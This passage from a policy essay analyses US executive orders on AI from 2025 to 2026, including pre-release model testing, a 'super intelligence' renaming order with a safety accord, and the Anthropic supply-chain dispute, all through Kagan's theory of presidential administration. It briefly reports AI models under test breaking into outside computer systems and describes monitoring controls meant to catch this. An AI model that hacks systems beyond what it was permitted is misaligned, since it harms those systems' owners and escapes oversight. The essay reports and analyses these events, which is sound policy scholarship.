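The order met resistance at once. Governor Gavin Newsom of California called it a "con", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025). Trump had also asked his advisers to draft recommendations for a federal law, which the White House published in March 2026. These were perhaps the order's most revealing result, because Trump would not need to ask Congress to displace state laws if he could do it himself. Senators were still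 drafting a bill to displace those laws in September 2026.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

Until the spring of 2026, Trump's AI orders mostly aimed to reduce restrictions on AI companies. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that the company said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then raised the idea of licensing AI models the way the FDA approves medicines.

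The White House settled on a much milder order and invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on May 21. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's concern that the order's voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice and help China catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed.

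Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). According to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the text was nearly identical to the leaked May draft. The main change shortened the period for which companies would share a new model with the government before releasing it, from up to 90 days to up to 30. The clause denying any power to license models was already in the May draft, so it did not result from Sacks's call.

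The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the first stage of the process, using classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, though people often describe them as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long those partners may have a model to themselves.

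All of this is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security adds that Trump could not have created one this way anyway, because he cited no statute that would support it. He did not use the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for his reporting requirement.

Most of the other clauses direct executive agencies to use powers they already have. The Department of Homeland Security had 30 days to issue directives on protecting civilian government networks. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse to work with companies to find and repair software flaws. The Attorney General was to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

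The testing framework was due in 60 days. On August 3 the White House said it had met the deadline, but it would not release the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Trump had classified the NSA's tests, but not the framework. According to sources in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), companies would submit versions of their models that were close to launch, and the framework appeared to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If so, it does not cover the Chinese models that most worry officials in Washington. Officials can also change an unpublished framework more easily than an executive order, since they can revise it without publishing anything.

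Four days after the June order, Trump issued a national security memorandum, which works much like an executive order for defense and intelligence agencies. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports that it directs these agencies to adopt AI faster but also to test it rigorously. It prohibits using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens, which adds little because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. A clause that lets agencies drop suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy may matter more. Klare connects this power to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

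### Was it a change of course?

In *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), lawyers at Arnold & Porter call the June order the administration's biggest step toward federal oversight of AI. Klare also sees a more cautious policy. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, written with Nguyen, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations describes the order as a first step by an administration that still wants to avoid regulation.

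CSIS thinks the order changed very little. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing center examine their models before release, so the order mainly brought in more agencies. The White House also presented the order as a continuation. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the order alongside the elimination of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

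The order did not increase companies' legal duties, as CSIS says, but Trump's aims had changed. In January 2025 he told officials to look for Biden-era policies that might hold AI developers back. By August 2026 his officials were asking developers for a month's access to their best models before anyone else got them.

How much this matters depends largely on what happens to a company that refuses to take part. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Arnold & Porter notes that the order specifies no consequences for staying out, which leaves agencies room to reward participation. Thierer's case would be much stronger if agencies began to buy only from companies that took part. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the NYU Stern Center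 for Business and Human Rights also sees the beginnings of a mandatory system in the order, but welcomes it.

Just Security rejects the idea of a pivot. It argues that Trump usually governs by executive discretion and deals with powerful companies, and that the June order lets the White House and the leading AI developers decide together who gets early access to new models. This explains why large companies might welcome a voluntary scheme, but not why Trump wanted one in June 2026 and had not wanted one a year earlier, which Mythos explains better.

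In about two months, people in the administration discussed licensing, prepared a 90-day voluntary review, cancelled it and approved a 30-day one. Congress did not vote on any of these steps. The episode is evidence that policy made by executive order can shift without a change of President. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that stability will have to come from Congress while a phone call can still change the policy.

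### "Super Intelligence" and the industry accord

On September 29 Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order directing executive agencies to write "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order applies the term to everything the government now calls AI.

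Trump's order that agencies call AI "super intelligence" left existing legal definitions unchanged, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*, because a President can choose his agencies' terms but cannot amend a statute. Laws such as the Advancing American AI Act therefore still apply to "artificial intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition and asked Congress to put the new term into law. More than two months later, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI". This suggests that agencies may be slow to carry out even a simple instruction on a trivial subject. Trump appears to have issued no further AI order by early December.

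On the day he signed the order, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It followed several incidents in which AI models under test had broken into outside computer systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including a check that they do not hack other systems
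- an internal team that tests whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements, so a company that skips its audit would not break the law. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that some signatories already had several of these practices in place. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety. The administration had used the same approach in March, when seven companies made a non-binding pledge to pay for their data centers' electricity, according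 to The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*.

Kagan's theory does not cover arrangements like these, because under the accord no agency uses any power from Congress.

### What could outlast Trump

A statute would protect these policies best, and Congress has many draft bills. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a House bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would also write some existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Trahan also co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would move oversight of the most advanced models to a civilian-led system.

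Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent harm, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In June, Trump had disclaimed the power to block models.

None of these proposals was close to passing that month. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Democrats then swept the elections. Any bill the outgoing Congress fails to pass by early January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Kagan attributed the growth in Clinton's directives to divided government, which could also give Trump a reason to issue more AI orders in his last two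 years.

Completed rules would last too, but Trump's main AI orders do not direct any agency to finish a notice-and-comment rule for AI developers. The FCC proceeding could lead to one. The policy on ideological bias depends on an OMB memorandum, which a later OMB can replace as easily as Trump's replaced Biden's guidance on agencies' use of AI. Writing the policy into the federal purchasing regulation would make it harder to remove. Individual contracts will keep their neutrality terms until they expire, although agencies can usually renegotiate them or end them early.

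Company commitments last as long as both the companies and the government want them. Pre-release testing began under Biden and spread to more companies under Trump. Ferren expects developers to keep cooperating, if only to head off stricter regulation. That motive would weaken under a President who didn't threaten stricter regulation.

The December order could have the most lasting effect, for or against Trump's policy. A new Attorney General could disband the litigation task force and drop its pending cases. But a Supreme Court ruling that the Constitution forbids a certain kind of state AI law would bind states long after Trump left office, and a ruling in the states' favor would last just as long.

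A successor could revoke Trump's orders as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. Thrower's research on revocations suggests that a Democratic successor would be especially likely to revoke the orders on ideological bias and state laws, the subjects on which the parties differ most. Pre-release testing has a better chance of lasting, because it has already survived one change of party and is useful to any President who wants to know what the next model can do.

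## Does presidential control of AI policy bring the accountability and competence Kagan expected?

A short-lived policy can still be worth having if voters know who is responsible for it and the government carries it out well. Kagan defended presidential administration on those two grounds, and her legal presumption depends on them. Her examples came from welfare, tobacco and guns, but her reasons are general enough to test on AI.

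### Can voters see who is responsible?

Kagan called bureaucracy "the ultimate black box of government". Voters rarely know which official wrote a rule, but when the President publicly takes charge of an agency's decision, they know whom to credit or blame.

Kagan also thought the President had better incentives than his rivals for control of the agencies, because he answers to a national electorate. She put little weight on the election itself, since a victory seldom shows that voters support any particular position. She put more weight on his continuing need for public support, whether for re-election or, in a second term, for his legacy and chosen successor. Agency staff, interest groups and congressional committees depend on narrower constituencies. She claimed only that Presidents follow public opinion more than these competitors do, not that they always follow it.

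The AI orders do well on visibility, because Biden and Trump signed and published theirs, making it clear whose policy they are. Trump's revocation of Biden's order also had the kind of electoral backing that Kagan thought rare, because the Republican platform had promised it.

Trump's order against state AI laws fits Kagan's argument less well. She expected Congress to serve local and special interests more than the President does. But the Senate had almost unanimously rejected a similar policy, and the narrow interests of a few committees can't easily explain such a lopsided vote.

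The public also learns little from a signature about who persuaded the President. Kagan conceded that a President who hides his involvement is freer to favor special interests, which is why she preferred Clinton's public directives to Reagan's confidential reviews. The June 2026 order on advanced AI was public, but the phone call that delayed it was private, and the administration has not released the testing framework. Voters can hold Trump responsible for the order, but they can't judge how strict the testing is.

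### Did agencies carry out the orders?

Kagan used "effectiveness" partly to mean coordination, a President's ability to make agencies with overlapping duties follow one plan. She cared more about what Alexander Hamilton called "energy", the capacity to push new policies through a slow bureaucracy when Congress is deadlocked. Stephen Breyer, now a retired Supreme Court justice, had proposed a corps of regulatory experts to coordinate agencies. Kagan replied that the corps would lack democratic backing and might become as slow as the agencies.

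Agencies showed little energy in carrying out the early AI orders. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford studied Trump's 2019 order on AI leadership, his 2020 order on trustworthy AI, and the AI in Government Act, a 2020 statute. They searched public sources for evidence that officials had met the 45 requirements they identified in these texts, and could confirm fewer than 40 percent. Nearly half the agencies they examined, including some that were clearly using machine learning, had not published a required list of their AI uses. GAO found in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had reported AI uses, about 1,200 in all, but 15 of those 20 had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data.

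The Stanford method misses work that officials did but never published, so actual compliance was probably higher. Higher compliance would support the case for effectiveness but not for accountability, because voters can't judge work they can't see. Trump also signed the 2020 order only seven weeks before leaving office, so most of the work fell to his successor's administration.

Agencies carried out Biden's 2023 order much more fully. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI counted 150 requirements in it and tracked them publicly. After 90 days, they could not confirm from public documents everything the White House said was finished. GAO reviewed 13 management and staffing requirements due by March 2024 and reported in September that agencies had fully implemented all of them. In October, the White House said agencies had completed every action due in the first year, more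 than 100, on schedule.

OMB's guidance on agencies' use of AI supports Kagan's view more directly. In the AI in Government Act, Congress told OMB to issue guidance by September 2021, and OMB missed that deadline by two and a half years. Biden gave OMB 150 days, and it finished on the 150th. His deadline had no more legal force than Congress's, but it had White House backing.

These tallies mostly count documents, meetings and appointments. They show that officials did what Biden told them, but not that AI became safer or that agencies used it better.

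### What does reversal cost?

Kagan included the ability to "modify, or revoke" regulations in her definition of energy. On her account, the revocation of Biden's order looks like the system working, since voters chose a President with different views and the policy changed the day he took office. She acknowledged an objection that goes back to James Madison, that a government able to act this easily risks "both tyranny and instability". She answered that the need for public support would restrain the President, as would Congress, the agencies, interest groups and the courts. She also thought government's ability to act mattered more than avoiding every mistake.

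Reversing Biden's reporting requirement probably cost AI developers very little, since the paperwork would have been trivial next to the cost of training a large model. Reversal wastes more work once people have prepared for a policy. Chip exporters, for example, had months to prepare for the export rule that the Commerce Department then abandoned. Agencies wrote plans for complying with OMB's 2024 guidance, then had to write new ones when OMB replaced it a year later. Repeated reversals also give companies and officials a reason to do the minimum and wait for the next election, though this effect is hard to measure.

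Kagan wanted courts to be more tolerant of such changes. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Kagan suggested reserving this deference for decisions in which the President played a substantial, public part. Judges tended to distrust changes in an agency's reading, but she thought a change that followed an election deserved more deference.

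Kagan also wanted judges to be less demanding about an agency's reasoning when the President had openly taken responsibility for the decision in advance. The agency would still not be allowed to ignore obvious alternatives or contrary evidence.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that *Chevron* had let agencies keep changing course, leaving people in an "eternal fog of uncertainty". He said an agency's reading deserves particular respect when it dates from around the time of the statute and has stayed the same since, which is nearly the opposite of Kagan's proposal. Kagan, by then a justice, dissented, arguing among other things that agencies report to a President who answers to the public, while judges do not.

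*Loper Bright* makes it harder for agencies to extend old statutes to AI. If the FCC decided that its existing powers covered AI models, a court would owe that reading no deference. The ruling does not stop a President from steering discretion that Congress has clearly given to an agency.

Kagan's other proposal, on agencies' reasoning, survives *Loper Bright* in principle, but the Supreme Court has not adopted it. The Court moved slightly toward it in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), when it held that an agency changing its policy needs good reasons but does not have to show that they are better than the reasons for the old policy.

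### Who decides what the tests show?

Kagan thought Presidents should leave purely scientific findings alone but could decide how much risk to accept when the science was uncertain. In AI testing, how often a model succeeds in breaking into a computer is a scientific finding, while deciding what success rate should lead the government to ask for early access is largely a political judgment.

By that standard, a President may choose what government scientists study. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Commerce Department's testing center to evaluate Chinese models, including for agreement with Communist Party positions. In September 2025 the center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Commerce Secretary Lutnick celebrated the result as proof of American dominance. A politically welcome result isn't necessarily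 wrong, and the center published figures that outsiders could examine.

The plan's instruction that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework is harder to defend on Kagan's terms. The framework is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Deciding which harms deserve attention is partly a value judgment, but whether AI systems spread misinformation is a factual question, and the White House should have left it to NIST to answer.

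The June 2026 order makes this limit hard to enforce because the NSA's tests are classified. If the White House overruled the testers about what a model could do, the public would probably never find out.

### Decisions about particular companies

Kagan also thought Presidents should not direct prosecutions. They could set general enforcement priorities, but she worried that "personal favors and vendettas" would influence decisions about particular people and companies. She had serious doubts about a President ordering even a civil suit against a company such as Microsoft. She wanted Presidents to stay out of agency adjudication too, in which officials decide individual cases, because the person or company affected is entitled to a fair hearing.

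In 2026 Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using one company's AI. Kagan's limits on presidential control concern prosecution and adjudication, so they apply to this purchasing decision at most by analogy. But her reasons for them are relevant.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

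On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The company publicly refused on February 26.

The next afternoon Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. The post cited no statute. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label on X and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

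Agencies began to comply the same day. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and internal State Department messages called for canceling everything with Anthropic "ASAP", "[p]er POTUS". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traditionally an independent agency, rejected a request to use Claude. Officials were far slower to start writing "super intelligence" instead of "AI", which suggests that their speed depends on how urgently they think the President wants something done, as well as on how easy it is.

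Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued two designations under different statutes, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond first. The statute behind the designation in her case concerned sabotage by an adversary and did not let Hegseth ban contractors from unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Lin also ruled that eight agencies outside the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when they followed Trump's directive.

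She accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had no power to issue the directive, because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The ruling therefore leaves a President in control of purchasing but limits how he may use that control.

The federal appeals court in Washington, however, declined to pause the other designation in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. The ruling covers contractors'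 use of Claude in those systems, but not the rest of the government. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering further review. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The episode reflects poorly on presidential competence, even if the Pentagon had good reasons to want another supplier. The California court noted that the memorandum justifying the designation was dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced it. The memorandum's author, Emil Michael, was also negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence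 showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage an update. That worry is more plausible, but Kagan wanted expert analysis to inform a decision, and it can hardly do so if officials write it afterward.

Trump and Hegseth were very open in their two posts about whose decision it was. Kagan expected such openness to bring accountability by helping voters judge a President. In this case, Judge Lin used the posts as evidence of retaliation.

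The costs spread beyond Anthropic. Trade associations told the court about canceled contracts and frozen partnerships, and one Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the FDA. Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. These were interested parties, but the government's own conduct was also inconsistent. Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had started using Mythos by April. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

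A smaller case comes closer to the limit Kagan set on presidential involvement in adjudication. The AI Action Plan called for a review of the FTC's past orders and for changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. The White House's instruction was general and did not name Rytr, so it was more like the broad enforcement policy that Kagan allowed. But the FTC was an independent agency reopening a finished case against one company, and Kagan would have wanted the President to stay out. The instruction may not have been decisive, since the FTC's chairman had opposed the original order.

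### Three critics

Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks Kagan was right about the benefits of presidential control but wrong about the risks. In *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (Legal Planet, 2021), he argued that White House staff care about costs, benefits and the President's agenda, and that only the agency is committed to the statute it administers. He wanted the White House to publish its changes to draft rules, and courts to examine reversals more closely. In *Pushing Back Against Presidential Power* (Legal Planet, 2017), he had rejected binding presidential directives altogether. He wrote that an agency head who disagrees should be able to make the President choose between firing her and letting her decide.

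The Anthropic case supports Farber's worry about statutes. Congress had required the Pentagon to consider less drastic measures before excluding a supplier, and the California court found no sign that the Pentagon had done so. But the head of the department was the one who skipped that step, so leaving the decision to him would not have helped. Farber's argument is also weaker for AI than for pollution, his own field, because Congress has passed few AI statutes for agencies to be committed to. Kagan's own reply was that agencies also respond to lobbying, congressional pressure and self-interest, and that courts can enforce the statute against a President's wishes.

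Kovacs (2021), in *From Presidential Administration to Bureaucratic Dictatorship*, argues that Kagan neglected the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs notice-and-comment rulemaking and much judicial review of agencies. In her view, Congress had already chosen to control agencies through public participation, transparency, deliberation and uniformity, and Kagan substituted her own preference for efficiency and accountability. Kovacs thinks the result has helped move the United States toward authoritarianism. She also draws on scholars who reject Kagan's assumption that Presidents want agencies to work well, because some Presidents have deliberately weakened them.

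Kagan discussed public participation at length and concluded that the formal comment process produced little real exchange even without presidential involvement. She also argued that courts could review an agency's action under the Act when the President had ordered it. The California ruling supports that argument, because Lin applied the Act to the agencies that obeyed Trump, although she could not apply it to Trump himself.

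Kovacs's argument is stronger for AI orders that never lead to a rule. The White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000, but unlike an agency proposing a rule, it had no legal duty to answer the significant ones. The public had no comparable chance to comment on the 2026 testing framework.

Pierce (2026), in *Justice Kagan’s Presidential Administration Article Twenty-Five Years Later*, argues that Kagan described agency adjudication inaccurately even in 2001 and did not foresee how much it would change. He also questions her preference for Clinton's personal and political style over Reagan's system, which relied more on data and analysis by civil servants. That contrast is sharper for executive orders on AI because OMB requires cost-benefit analysis of agencies' major rules but not of the President's own orders.

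Pierce concludes that Justice Kagan "almost certainly disagrees with virtually everything that Professor Kagan said", which seems too strong. Kagan's *Loper Bright* dissent repeated the argument that agencies are accountable through the President, and her 2025 dissent in the *Slaughter* case defended the independent agencies that she had accepted in her article. She may well have changed her mind about how far to trust Presidents with the power she described, but neither dissent shows whether she did.
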